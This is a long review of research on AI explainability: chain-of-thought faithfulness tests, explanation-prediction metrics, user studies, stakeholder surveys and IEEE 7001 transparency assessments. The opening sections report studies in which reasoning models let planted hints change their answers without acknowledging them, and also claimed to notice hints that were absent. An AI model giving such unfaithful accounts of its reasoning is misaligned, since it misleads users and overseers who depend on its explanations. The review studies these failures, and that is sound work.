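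*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models' written reasoning acknowledged it in 69.7% of them. This rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did. When hints that appealed to a user's opinion changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged them in only 53.9% of cases.

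Reasoning models write a long working text before a shorter final answer, and many products show users only the answer. In a keyword search, Young found the hint in about 87.5% of the working texts but only 28.6% of the answers. Young suspects that the models suppress the information, though answers may also omit it simply because they are shorter. Either way, a person who asks a chatbot "why?" and reads only the answer would usually not learn about the hint.

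Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, reports a much lower figure, with eleven leading models mentioning the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials in December 2025. But that percentage is of all trials, including those in which the model ignored the hint and answered correctly. An explanation isn't faulty for omitting a hint that had no effect, so the two percentages aren't comparable.

In Mehta's study, telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference to how often they reported hints. Telling them to look for hints and report them raised the rate to 100%, but the models also reported hints in 68.2% of questions that had none, and their accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points. An operator therefore can't solve the problem just by asking for full disclosure.

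Mehta also asked each model afterwards whether it had noticed a hint, and 99.4% of the replies were yes. Mehta concludes that the models had seen the hints and chosen not to report them. The evidence for this is weak, because the hint was still in the conversation when the model was asked, so the model could have found it then. The high rate of false reports also suggests that models tend to find hints when asked about them.

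*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models also give misleading reasoning in response to ordinary questions, without planted hints. Some models had systematic biases that they never mentioned, and some used plainly illogical shortcuts. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, though not perfectly so.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues, however, that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, and that searching for mentions of the hint can mislead, because a model may also mention one that had no influence on it. Young reports that results depend on the scoring method, with three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases giving overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

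### Can the reasons predict the next answer?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoid the question of what an explanation should mention. Their test is whether it helps an observer to predict the model's answer in a similar case. A model might, for example, judge whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. A second language model, the predictor, then guesses what the first would answer about a patient who differs in one or two details. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

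$$\mathrm{NSG}=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{with}}-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If the explanation raises the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, it removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the score is 0.3.

The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, employment, income and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 0.11 to 0.37. They helped more than explanations written by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanation of itself contains some information that an outsider couldn't supply.

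Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, breaking the clear rule that a reader would have taken from its first answer.

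The method checks explanations against the model's actual answers, a strength it shares with the direct queries that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. But the predictors were language models, and people may not get the same benefit.

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested people. They showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and asked them to predict its answer to a related question, first without its explanation and then with it. The volunteers' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. In one case, GPT-4's explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A volunteer took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

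Language models in the same study gained far more from the explanations than people did. The weaker of two models improved by about 30 percentage points on average and the stronger by about 15. On the questions that people also answered, a language model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, so language models are poor substitutes for human readers, at least in this task. The human sample was small, and the same people saw each question twice, so some of their extra confidence may have come from seeing the question again. The gap between their confidence and their accuracy is still a warning sign, particularly for anyone who judges an explanation by how confident it makes people.

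### Simple models, visible models and over-reliance

Earlier experiments had found that seeing more of a model can make people worse at catching its errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran several experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either two features or eight, and its formula was either visible or hidden. People who saw the formula with two features were best at predicting the model's output, but they didn't follow its advice more closely. People who could see a formula were also less able to notice and correct the model's large mistakes, which the researchers thought was likely due to information overload.

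This complicates the case for interpretable models. A short formula helped people understand what the model would do, which is the purpose of the first user level in IEEE 7001. But spotting an unusual apartment that the formula handles badly is a different task, and the extra numbers may have distracted people from it. An interpretable model makes it possible to find errors but doesn't ensure that a busy person will look for them.

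Experts can over-rely on explanations too. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use two interpretability tools, SHAP and generalised additive models, and then surveyed another 197. Many trusted the tools too much or misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite this study as a reason to be cautious when practitioners report that explanations help them.

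Results were better for a robot whose makers could show its actual decision process. In *Improving Robot Transparency*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) had untrained observers watch a small mobile robot, on video or in person. Those who also saw a live display of the plan its software was following understood the robot's behaviour substantially better. In one version of the experiment, better understanding also went with a stronger impression that the robot was "thinking", so a display that improves understanding can also encourage a mistaken idea about the robot.

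The source of the explanation may account for the difference from Kaur's study as much as the audience does. The robot followed an explicit plan, which the display could copy directly, while a SHAP chart comes from a separate calculation that the reader has to understand first.

### Global against local, and the effect on decisions

Few experiments compare global with local explanations directly. In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (2021), Huber and colleagues did so with software that had learned to play a video game. For the global explanation, they showed people short clips of the software playing in important situations. For the local one, they added heat maps of what it attended to at each moment. Clips of important situations clearly improved people's understanding compared with randomly chosen clips. Adding the heat maps made no significant difference in most cases.

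This doesn't show whether global or local explanations are better for a refused borrower. The participants had to understand the software's general strategy, a task that favours global information, and heat maps are only one type of local explanation. A fair comparison for lending would also test whether people could find an error in their own application.

Understanding a system is also only a step towards making better decisions with it. Schemmer and colleagues (2022) statistically combined the results of earlier experiments in a meta-analysis and found no benefit from explanations beyond that of seeing the AI's prediction. In a larger meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two performed better alone. Whether the AI came with an explanation made no significant difference.

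Averages over such varied experiments can hide explanations that work well for a particular purpose. Most of the pooled studies measured whether decisions were correct, so they give little guidance on explanations meant to help someone contest a decision. The results still count against a general claim that adding an explanation will improve human oversight. A hospital that makes this claim about its own system should test it there, with its own staff.

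### Explanation Navigator: correcting what people read into an explanation

One response to these disappointing results is to adapt the explanation to the reader. According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Hoffman analyzed 34 explanation systems from 2019–2021 and concluded that interactive adaptation helped understanding the most but was used the least.

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) first studied how people come to misread explanations. They interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Each person saw SHAP values, a counterfactual explanation and ICE curves for one applicant, and used each of the three to answer the same four questions.

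The nine participants correctly read information given directly in an explanation. When information they needed was missing, they usually didn't notice and made up a rule to fill the gap. Four used a feature's negative SHAP value to infer how the score would respond if that feature changed, an inference that Bilodeau and colleagues proved unsafe. Seven assumed that the features in a counterfactual were the most important for the original score. All nine judged a feature's importance by the steepness or shape of its ICE curves.

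Showing all three explanations side by side didn't reliably help, although together they contained every answer. People picked a favourite and used the others to confirm what they already believed. A chatbot that supplied the right explanation for each question didn't help reliably either, because it never told people why their first reading was wrong.

Explanation Navigator is a chatbot designed to supply that missing step. It identifies the person's question and checks whether the explanation on the screen answers it. If not, it explains why and provides one that does. The language model interprets the questions and writes the replies, but ordinary software calculates the explanations, which reduces the risk of invented numbers.

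In an online experiment, 316 people saw either SHAP values or ICE curves. For each type, one group had only the explanation and a short note on what it showed, a second could also use a chatbot that pointed out unsupported interpretations, and a third had the full Navigator. Everyone then answered, without the chatbot, ten questions about new applicants. The correct answer to six of the questions was "cannot tell from this explanation".

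| Share of correct answers | Explanation only | Chatbot that explains limits | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| SHAP, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

People's scores on the answerable questions rose, whereas they should have fallen if the chatbot had simply taught people to reply "cannot tell" more often. Practice may account for part of the gain over the first group, which spent about ten minutes on the study while the others spent about sixteen. It is less likely to explain the full Navigator's advantage over the simpler chatbot, because those two groups took almost the same time.

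Even with the Navigator, people misread more than a third of the unanswerable questions. The test also came straight after the conversation, so nobody knows how long the improvement lasts. The questions people typed into the chatbots may matter more to designers than the scores, because 77.5% of them asked for something that the explanation on the screen couldn't provide. Level 3 for users in IEEE 7001 would allow a "why" button that returns a single chart, but people will often have questions that the chart can't answer and make up their own answers.

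### One set of SHAP values, three audiences

*Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) presents XstrAI, a system that adapts the wording of an explanation to its audience. It starts from a fixed record of one prediction and its SHAP values and writes separate accounts for a patient, a clinician and a data scientist. One language model plans the account, a second writes it and a third checks it against the record. In one case the checker rejected a draft written for a patient, which listed high blood pressure and gender among the reasons for a positive stroke prediction although both had pushed the model towards a negative one.

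The researchers tested the system on models that predict diabetes and stroke, mainly using other language models as judges. The judges ranked its explanations first among 14 versions for both clinicians and patients, and third for data scientists, for whom a single prompt naming the audience worked better. The judges agreed closely about the explanations for patients and data scientists but not about those for clinicians, so the first-place ranking for clinicians is less certain.

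Adapting the text for patients made it less faithful to the SHAP values. When a language model extracted the direction of each feature's effect from the text, the direction matched the SHAP value almost every time in the accounts for clinicians and data scientists, but only 69.8% of the time in those for patients. The patient version also left out the numbers and deliberately moved features that patients can change, such as body mass index, up the list. This makes the account more practical but encourages readers to treat an attribution as advice, for example by inferring that losing weight would lower the predicted risk.

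Only 15 people rated the accounts, five for each audience, and lay volunteers stood in for patients. On a five-point scale, the clinicians rated their accounts 4.7 for being understandable and 4.1 for increasing their trust, while the stand-in patients rated theirs 4.2 and 3.0. Nobody checked whether the readers understood the predictions correctly. These ratings can't show that the accounts work, since the volunteers in Hong and Roth's study became much more confident but hardly more accurate.

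### Who has taken part

The table sorts the participants by the groups in IEEE 7001 and adds data scientists, who have no scale of their own in the standard.

| Group | Participants | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Users without technical training | 9 interviewees and 316 people online (Xuan and colleagues); 5 stand-in patients (Musicco and colleagues); apartment-price participants | Reading of explanations, ratings, prediction of the model and correction of its errors |
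| Professional users | 5 clinicians (Musicco and colleagues) | Ratings |
| General public and bystanders | Observers of a robot | Understanding of its behaviour |
| Certifiers, accident investigators, lawyers | None | – |
| Data scientists and researchers | About 50 in two studies (Krishna and colleagues); 208 in the study of SHAP and additive models; 5 raters | Views on disagreement, use of tools, ratings |

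The robot's observers most closely resemble bystanders, but they had agreed to watch it and knew it was the subject of a study. A real bystander may have only a few seconds to recognise a machine and work out whether it is recording. The experiments also included no refused applicants. The online participants read about somebody else's credit application, so they had no money at stake and no decision to contest.

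The gap for the three expert groups is the most serious, because they have the greatest access to a system and the most responsibility for finding its faults. An experiment with them would be easy to design. Researchers could plant a known fault in a model, such as a dependence on postcode, then give one group of certifiers SHAP values and let another group run the model on inputs of their choice. They could then count how many in each group found the fault and how many reported faults that did not exist.

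## Surveys and interviews: what different groups want and get

Most of the experiments gave people an explanation and measured how they responded to it. In practice, a company first has to decide to provide one, and the recipient may have wanted something else. Interviews and surveys cover both what companies decide and what recipients want, although what people say they need may differ from what would help them.

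### Who received explanations in 2020

Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, interviewed about fifty people from around thirty organisations. About twenty were data scientists whose teams didn't yet use explanation methods, and the rest described how their organisations used them. Local explanations went mostly to the engineers who built the models, who used them to check the models before release. Of the eight deployments the paper lists, five served engineers, three served other staff, such as loan officers, and none served the people the models were used to assess.

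One organisation calculated Shapley values for lenders' credit models. Risk analysts used these to check whether each model relied on the features a human would use, and loan officers could look at them too. Customer-support staff could use them to tell a borrower, for example, that age accounted for 55% of the decision, though that percentage means little without a baseline. The organisation did not show borrowers the values but hoped to do so one day.

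Engineers at another company, which analysed videos of drivers, used heat maps to find a fault in their detector for raised cheeks. It relied on the mouth, because people usually raise their cheeks when they smile. But averaging the heat maps over all of the company's 100 million video frames produced nothing meaningful. An insurer wanted to show customers which earlier drivers had most influenced their premium, but the calculation was too slow, and the drivers it picked out were mostly unlike ordinary customers.

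The interviewees gave several other reasons for keeping explanations inside the company. Explanations often conflicted with the views of experts in the field, which organisations treated as the standard of correctness. Counterfactuals could describe changes that nobody could make, and some explanations risked exposing private data. Many organisations had never decided what purpose explanations should serve.

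No interviewee reported deploying a global method, although some had studied such methods in research. Bhatt and colleagues chose to focus on local methods, so they may have missed some of what interviewees could have told them about global ones.

### What has changed since

The law is clearer than it was in 2020. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a company in the EU that makes a fully automated decision takes a legal risk if it withholds the explanation entirely. Language models have also changed who receives explanations, since anyone can ask a chatbot for its reasons and get an immediate answer. This avoids the delay that troubled the insurer, though it's still uncertain whether the reasons are true.

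Practitioners' own difficulties look much the same. For *Position*, Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 43 people about a recent project, 34 of whom had used post-hoc methods. Feature attribution was still the most common type, at 70.6%. Asked whom the explanations were for, 61.8% of the 34 named machine-learning researchers and practitioners, 50% named experts in other fields and 29.4% named non-experts. (They could choose more than one answer.)

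Non-experts were the smallest audience, but not a negligible one. The survey doesn't establish that more of them receive explanations than in 2020, because 70.6% of its 34 respondents worked in academia and only 17.6% in industry, and because an intended reader may never see the explanation.

Fifteen of the 34 (44.1%) didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation. The same number found the results hard to understand or to explain to end users. The interviews in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* also identified judging the quality of explanations as a main challenge. Other answers suggest why practitioners struggle:

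| What the 34 respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% |
| Chose a method because it was popular | 47.1% |
| Chose a method because rigorous research supported it | 29.4% |
| Compared explanations with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| Ran a user study | 11.8% |
| Did not check whether explanations were correct | 23.5% |

Even so, 76.5% said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. Data scientists in experiments over-trusted the same kinds of tools, so this satisfaction is weak evidence that the explanations were right.

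The other nine respondents had used only interpretable models. All of them reported moderate or significant help, but three had trouble understanding the results or explaining them to end users. Nine people are too few for a firm conclusion, but their answers fit the earlier point that an interpretable model is useful only to readers who can follow it.

Researchers mostly don't provide what these practitioners lack. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 papers, of which 77% proposed new methods, 11% formally defined explainability, and 11% included a user study. The team checked 25 of the model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, so the percentages are approximate, but errors at that rate would not explain such a large difference.

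They conclude that the field should settle its definitions and tests before it produces many more methods. Deep learning succeeded in the opposite order, with working methods first and theory later, but they argue that it could measure progress by the accuracy of its predictions, and explanation research has no equivalent measure. The practitioners' answers support this argument, because if nearly half of a sample of users can't tell a good explanation from a bad one, the field has no obvious way to discard bad methods.

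### What users, builders and policymakers say they get

*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey about generative AI, such as chatbots, conducted between October 2025 and April 2026. It compares 250 users with 94 builders, who develop AI or put it into products, and 56 policymakers, who work in or advise on AI regulation.

Smith and colleagues recruited 290 of the 400 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 110 through professional networks, so the sample was not random. Users came mainly from Prolific and policymakers mainly from the networks. The paper gives conflicting accounts of where most of the builders came from. Participants lived in 27 countries, but two-thirds were in the United States or South Africa, and all had to speak English.

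Users, builders and policymakers all said that what matters most in an AI tool is that its output is accurate and that it protects their data. Builders were more likely than users to want to understand how the tool works. About a third of policymakers prioritized knowing that AI had produced an output, compared with 13–15% of users and builders.

Smith and colleagues therefore object to calling laws such as Article 50 of the AI Act "transparency" legislation and prefer "disclosure". But their finding doesn't show that disclosure notices are unimportant. People who open a chatbot already know what they are using, so notices matter most to people who encounter AI without knowing it, including bystanders, and the survey had no group for them.

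The survey then covered 13 features that could make an AI tool more transparent. A person might see six of them while using the tool: a label on AI output, a plain-language explanation, an indication of confidence, limits on what the tool is suitable for, sources, and the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model). The other seven concern governance: information about training data, public documentation, reports on social and environmental impact, independent audits, benchmark results, privacy information, and a way to challenge an output.

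Participants rated the importance of each feature from 1 to 5 and said whether an AI tool they used had it. Smith and colleagues put both answers on a scale from 0 to 100 and subtracted one from the other:

$$\text{gap}=25\,(\bar r-1)-100\cdot\frac{\text{yes}}{\text{yes}+\text{no}}$$

*r̄* is the average rating, and "yes" and "no" count the people who gave each answer about availability. Suppose 100 users rate independent audits at 4.2 on average, which converts to 80. If 30 say their tool has them, 30 say it doesn't and 40 don't know, availability is 50% and the gap is 30 points.

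| | Users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean importance | 81.9 | 83.7 | 83.2 |
| Mean availability | 46.9% | 65.1% | 60.2% |
| Mean gap | 35 | 17 | 22 |
| Gap for confidence | 55 | 29 | 30 |
| Smallest gap | 20 (limits) | 7 (privacy) | 4 (sources) |
| Current practice reflects their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Aware of model cards | 32% | 76% | 70% |
| Aware of system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |

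(A note to the paper's main chart gives slightly different mean gaps of 35.6, 19.4 and 23.0.)

The three groups value the features almost equally, so the difference in their gaps comes from what they believe is available. Users clearly have a larger gap than builders, but it is much less certain whether policymakers or builders have the larger gap. With only 56 policymakers and 94 builders, the standard errors of their mean gaps are 4.4 and 3.2 points, so a difference of 4 or 5 points could easily be chance.

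Smith and colleagues interpret the pattern as a sign of power, because builders decide which features exist and in what form, so the features suit builders. Another explanation is that builders know where to look. About 80% of builders but only 66% of users said that privacy information was available, although companies usually publish it for everyone. The survey measured perceived availability and didn't check the tools, which differed between participants, so it can't show that companies withhold more from users.

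A privacy policy that nobody finds would not count as transparency under ISO/IEC's newer definition. Model cards, and the system cards that describe whole systems, have the same problem because most users had never heard of them. Users who had heard of them rated the usefulness of system cards at 69 out of 100, compared with 80 among builders.

Some gaps may look too small because the formula leaves out people who answered "don't know". For independent audits, 121 of the 400 participants couldn't say whether their tool had them. In the example above, counting the 40 unsure users as "no" would raise the gap from 30 points to 50. Smith and colleagues excluded such answers because a person might never have looked for the feature or might not have understood the question, but an audit doesn't reassure someone who can't tell whether it exists.

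Smith and colleagues also held a focus group with 20 of the users. Participants wanted sources so they could check answers, and they asked where their data went. One asked of the companies, "Who is going to hold them responsible?", a question that an explanation of a model's output could not answer.

### How the task changes the answer

The survey also tested whether priorities change with the situation. Everyone first imagined asking a chatbot where the magnetic North Pole is. Then users imagined asking about a headache that had lasted four hours, policymakers imagined asking about transparency standards for a briefing, and builders imagined choosing a model for a customer-service chatbot. Each time, participants picked the features they would find most useful. The table shows how often each of six features was among a participant's top three.

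| Feature | North Pole (everyone) | Headache (users) | Briefing (policymakers) | Choosing a model (builders) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 74% | 66% | 54% | 55% |
| Sources | 64% | 74% | 73% | 43% |
| Confidence | 48% | 39% | 45% | 48% |
| Training data | 20% | 22% | 20% | 31% |
| Limits | 14% | 44% | 18% | 38% |
| Independent audit | 6% | 4% | 5% | 13% |

Among users alone, the share choosing limits rose from 12% in the North Pole task to 44% in the headache task. The share of builders who chose at least one governance feature rose from 56% to 77% when they had to select a model. Policymakers' choices hardly shifted towards governance features. Smith and colleagues suggest this was because the policymakers' second task, like their first, was to judge a chatbot's answer. A task closer to their work, such as deciding whether to approve a system, might have produced a different result.

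The same people did change their choices between scenarios, but the reason is less clear because the stakes, the task and the wording all changed together. In the North Pole scenario, the limit offered was that the tool was for study support and not for final academic claims, which hardly matters to someone looking up a location. In the headache scenario, it was a warning to consult a medical professional. Some users may have chosen the medical warning because it was better advice.

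The survey also gave sample text for each option. In the sample for an explanation, a chatbot described how it had found its answer, and in the sample for confidence, it said it was 96% confident. A chatbot's explanation of itself can be false, and a confidence figure of 96% helps only if about 96% of the answers given that figure are right. The survey therefore shows strong demand for both features, but it doesn't show that a company would meet that demand by adding them.

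### Are fixed stakeholder groups the right unit?

IEEE 7001 sets transparency levels for five fixed groups, and Smith and colleagues sorted their participants into three. Critics of such schemes argue that a person's group is a poor guide to what they need.

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) proposes describing what people know separately from what they want to do. A doctor and a patient may both count as "end users" of a diagnostic model, but they need different explanations. The people a model affects may also be the first to notice its errors, though researchers tend to treat finding them as a job for developers.

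Their framework distinguishes three kinds of knowledge in three contexts. For a lending model, these might be:

| Context | Formal knowledge | Practical knowledge of tools | Personal knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | The mathematics of training | Using explanation software | Rules of thumb for settings |
| Lending | Theory of credit risk | Processing applications | Having been refused a loan |
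| Society | History of discrimination in lending | Everyday use of chatbots | Values and culture |

People's aims fall into three levels. The top level consists of the long-term goals of understanding a model and trusting it. The middle level has seven objectives, such as improving the model, complying with regulations, justifying an action or contesting a decision. The bottom level has five immediate tasks, such as judging whether a particular output is reliable. One task can serve several objectives. For instance, finding evidence of discrimination helps an engineer correct a model and a lawyer challenge it.

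Suresh and colleagues applied the framework to 58 papers on interpretability. Debugging a model appeared in 21 of them and contesting a decision in seven. They object to counterfactual explanations about an applicant's income because these put the burden of change on the applicant even if the model is at fault. The framework is based on the literature rather than interviews, so it shows that people in different roles can have the same needs, but not how often they do.

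For *Explainable AI* (2023), Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues interviewed 18 mid-career and senior professionals who had built or used AI or autonomous systems, many of them for military or intelligence work. At least 16 had held more than one role. Lawyers and contracting staff could want the same explanation, while two people in the same group could want different ones. Only about half expressed interest in receiving explanations.

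Many participants preferred to "poke around", trying inputs to see what the system did, so a "what if" function would suit them better than a prepared explanation. They also wanted examples of unusual cases, information about the data and access to engineers they trusted. Several needed to understand a system well enough to explain it to someone else. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) similarly describes explanation as teamwork, in which an employee may pass it on to the people affected.

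The interviews also cast doubt on Ward's guidance that developers need mostly global explanations and end users mostly local ones. Bhatt and colleagues found that engineers were using local explanations, while the professionals in Hoffman and colleagues' study talked more about how a system works in general than about single decisions. One developer linked the two kinds of explanation, saying, "Enough specific examples allow me to accept that there is a general explanation." None of these professionals was speaking as a borrower who had been refused a loan, and such a borrower might well care more about that decision than about how the system works in general.

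People in the same profession can need different explanations. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study of people who build news recommendation systems, cites research in which the explanations engineers needed when debugging models depended on their background and goals.

The practical case for fixed groups is that designers have to decide what to provide before they know who will ask or why. At that stage they can list a system's likely audiences, but not every task each person will bring. Hoffman and colleagues mention a demonstration by IBM with separate screens for a bank customer, a loan officer and a data scientist. They also arrange their own advice to developers by group, with entries for trainers, lawyers, evaluators and others, although they want readers to treat these as roles that one person may combine.

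A person's group also determines what they are allowed to see, which a description of their knowledge and needs leaves out. A refused applicant and a court may both want to know why a lender's model refused a loan. Under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the court can examine trade secrets that the applicant may never see. An accident investigator may need the full log, which could contain other people's data. Someone who changes roles gains or loses such access without any change in what they know.

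The 2026 survey partly supports both sides. The groups agreed on their main aims, and the same people changed their priorities when the task changed, as Suresh and colleagues would predict. But the mean gap was about twice as large for users as for builders, which Smith and colleagues could only discover by comparing groups. Builders know more about AI, so knowledge might explain the difference better than role does, but the comparison by role doesn't separate the two.

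A sensible compromise is to use stakeholder groups to decide who is entitled to information, and tasks to decide what form it should take. IEEE 7001 is compatible with this, because its groups are roles and one person can belong to several. However, some of its groups are too broad. The "users" in its examples include both clinicians using a diagnostic system and applicants assessed by a credit-scoring system. A designer could keep the single group but specify separately what a clinician needs to judge a diagnosis and what an applicant needs to contest a refusal.

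The surveys also provide less evidence about contesting a refusal than about any other task. Only 8% of participants put a way to challenge the answer among their top three features in the North Pole scenario, and the same share did so in the headache scenario. Neither scenario involved a decision about the participant, so participants had nothing to contest.

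## Case studies: assessed systems and investigated accidents

Surveys measure what people say they want to know about a system. Case studies add evidence from assessors and investigators who had to find out something about a particular machine. The IEEE 7001 drafters practised assessment on fictional robots, while accident investigators have had to explain real crashes involving driverless cars.

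### RoboTED, a talking teddy bear

RoboTED is an imaginary toy that Winfield and colleagues use to demonstrate a System Transparency Assessment (STA). It is a teddy bear with an internet connection to speech recognition software and a chatbot. Its eyes are cameras that recognise faces, and its motorised limbs let it shuffle and crawl.

An earlier ethical risk assessment had identified physical dangers, such as overheating batteries or tripping over the bear, as well as psychological ones. A child might become addicted to the toy or believe that it cares about them, and both the child and the parents might trust it too much. Hackers might obtain the child's pictures and voice recordings. The original design had no data log, which would have made it almost impossible to investigate an accident. The transparency assessment assumes that the makers have since added one.

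| Group | Level | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | Manual for parents on use, risks, hacking and deletion of personal data; interactive online guide for parents and children |
| General public | 1 | Announcement that it is a robot whenever it starts or wakes |
| Certifiers | 2 | Certificate under a European safety standard for electric toys; descriptions of the system and its validation |
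| Investigators | 2 | Time-stamped data log |
| Lawyers | 2 | Ethical risk assessment |

The assessment doesn't explain why the higher levels are missing, because an STA only records what a system has. Some gaps matter for this toy. For example, a visiting child may hear RoboTED announce itself but isn't told that its eyes are cameras. Information about sensors belongs to level 2 for the public, which RoboTED doesn't reach.

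The log may also miss what the bear said, which could be the most important evidence because several of the psychological risks come from conversation. Level 2 covers sensor inputs, user commands and the outputs of actuators (the parts that carry out the robot's actions), so it includes speech only if the assessor counts the loudspeaker as an actuator. However, a full record of conversations would add to the privacy risk by storing much of what a child says at home.

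### A cleaning robot for hospitals

The drafters' second example is a System Transparency Specification (STS). A fictional company called nextVac makes robot vacuum cleaners for homes and wants to design one for hospitals, clinics and care homes. It talks to healthcare staff, facilities managers and cleaning contractors, then writes the STS. A product specification and an ethical risk assessment follow.

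| Group | Level required | Planned evidence | Reason for not going higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | Manual on use and maintenance; interactive online guide | Few behaviours, shown by lights and sounds, so no complex interface |
| General public | 1 and 2 | Obvious machine appearance; lights and sounds; visible cues to the sensors; public information on stored data | None given |
| Certifiers | 3 | Safety certificate; descriptions of the system and its validation; high-level simulation | None given |
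| Investigators | 3 | Log in a standard format, including high-level decisions | Few behaviours and no learning |
| Lawyers | 4 | Quality certificate, ethical risk assessment, governance procedures and complete audit trails | None given |

The reason for stopping at level 3 for investigators is convincing for a simple robot. If the log shows an obstacle on the right and a decision to turn left, an engineer can look up the rule that connects them. But the reason would no longer hold if a software update replaced the rules with a trained model, so the company would need to review the specification first.

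The company also promises that the log will contain no personal data. This is hard to reconcile with the investigators' scale, which is cumulative and starts with a recording that can replay the robot's surroundings, including patients in a hospital corridor. Distance sensors would protect patients' privacy better than cameras, but an investigator might then be unable to tell what was in the robot's way, only that something was.

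The evidence for both robots consists of manuals, notices, certificates, logs and a simulation. None of it comes from a post-hoc explanation method, even though RoboTED uses face recognition and a chatbot. The examples also can't show whether two independent assessors would give a system the same transparency levels. Neither Winfield and colleagues nor the IEEE Standards Association, in its article on the published standard, reports an assessment of a real product.

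### A scoresheet for explanations

Winikoff and colleagues developed their XAI scoresheet to cover explanations in more detail than IEEE 7001 does. An assessor ticks boxes and writes short answers but does not calculate a numerical score. The assessor first records whether the source code, training data, developers and trusted experts in the field are accessible.

The section on global explanations covers how the system works and how well it performs, including its risks and limitations. For local explanations, the assessor records which types of question the system can answer and whether its answers include a confidence level. The assessor also records whether software generates the explanations or a person must assemble them.

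The scoresheet also covers veracity, Winikoff and colleagues' term for whether explanations match the system's actual reasons. The assessor rates the reliability of the explanations as low or high and notes what the developers did to ensure it. Explanations taken directly from the decision-making software, or from a log of what it did, can earn a high rating. If the explanations come from a separate model, the developers need to show that this model agrees with the decision-making software.

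An assessor can also test reliability by looking for two cases that share every feature mentioned in the explanation but have different outputs. Suppose the toy bank tells a low-income applicant for a large loan, "Your income is too low." The assessor submits an application with the same income and a small loan, and the model approves it. Income alone therefore can't account for the refusal. The test can't show whether the stated reason was invented or incomplete, but either is a problem for the applicant.

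Winikoff and colleagues compare their scoresheet with IEEE 7001 on one of the standard's own examples, an AI that suggests medical diagnoses.

| Information about explanations | Specified for clinicians in the IEEE 7001 example | Recorded in the scoresheet |
|---|---|---|
| How the system works | Yes | Yes |
| Answers to "why?" and "what if?" | Yes | Yes |
| Why this diagnosis and not another | No | Yes |
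| What would have to change to get a different recommendation | No | Yes |
| Confidence, and the range of cases an explanation covers | No | Yes |
| Whether explanations match the actual reasons | No | Yes |

Suppose the system suggests pneumonia and the doctor suspects tuberculosis. A list of symptoms that the two diseases share would answer "Why pneumonia?" but wouldn't help the doctor choose between them. The list could also be harmful if it were unrelated to how the system reached its suggestion. With the scoresheet, a hospital would see both problems before buying the system. But the scoresheet doesn't cover notices to bystanders, evidence from safety tests or event data recorders, so the hospital would still need something like IEEE 7001.

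### Six systems scored

Winikoff and colleagues tried the scoresheet on ChatGPT and five more specialised systems.

| System | Explanations available | Reliability | Who produces them |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, recommending activities for a city visit | Answers to many types of question | Unknown, so not dependable | Software |
| Generator of medical images | General information; only a confidence level for each image | – | – |
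| Service robot that plans tasks such as serving coffee | Answers to many types of question, from a log of actions and reasons | High | Developers, by hand |
| Simulated search-and-rescue drones | Several types of local explanation, from logs | High | Software |
| Groups of agents that learn by trial and error | Summary of their behaviour; answers to three types of question | High | Software |
| Taxi scheduler that combines planning and learning | Reasons for plans, but none from its deep-learning part | High for the planning part | By hand |

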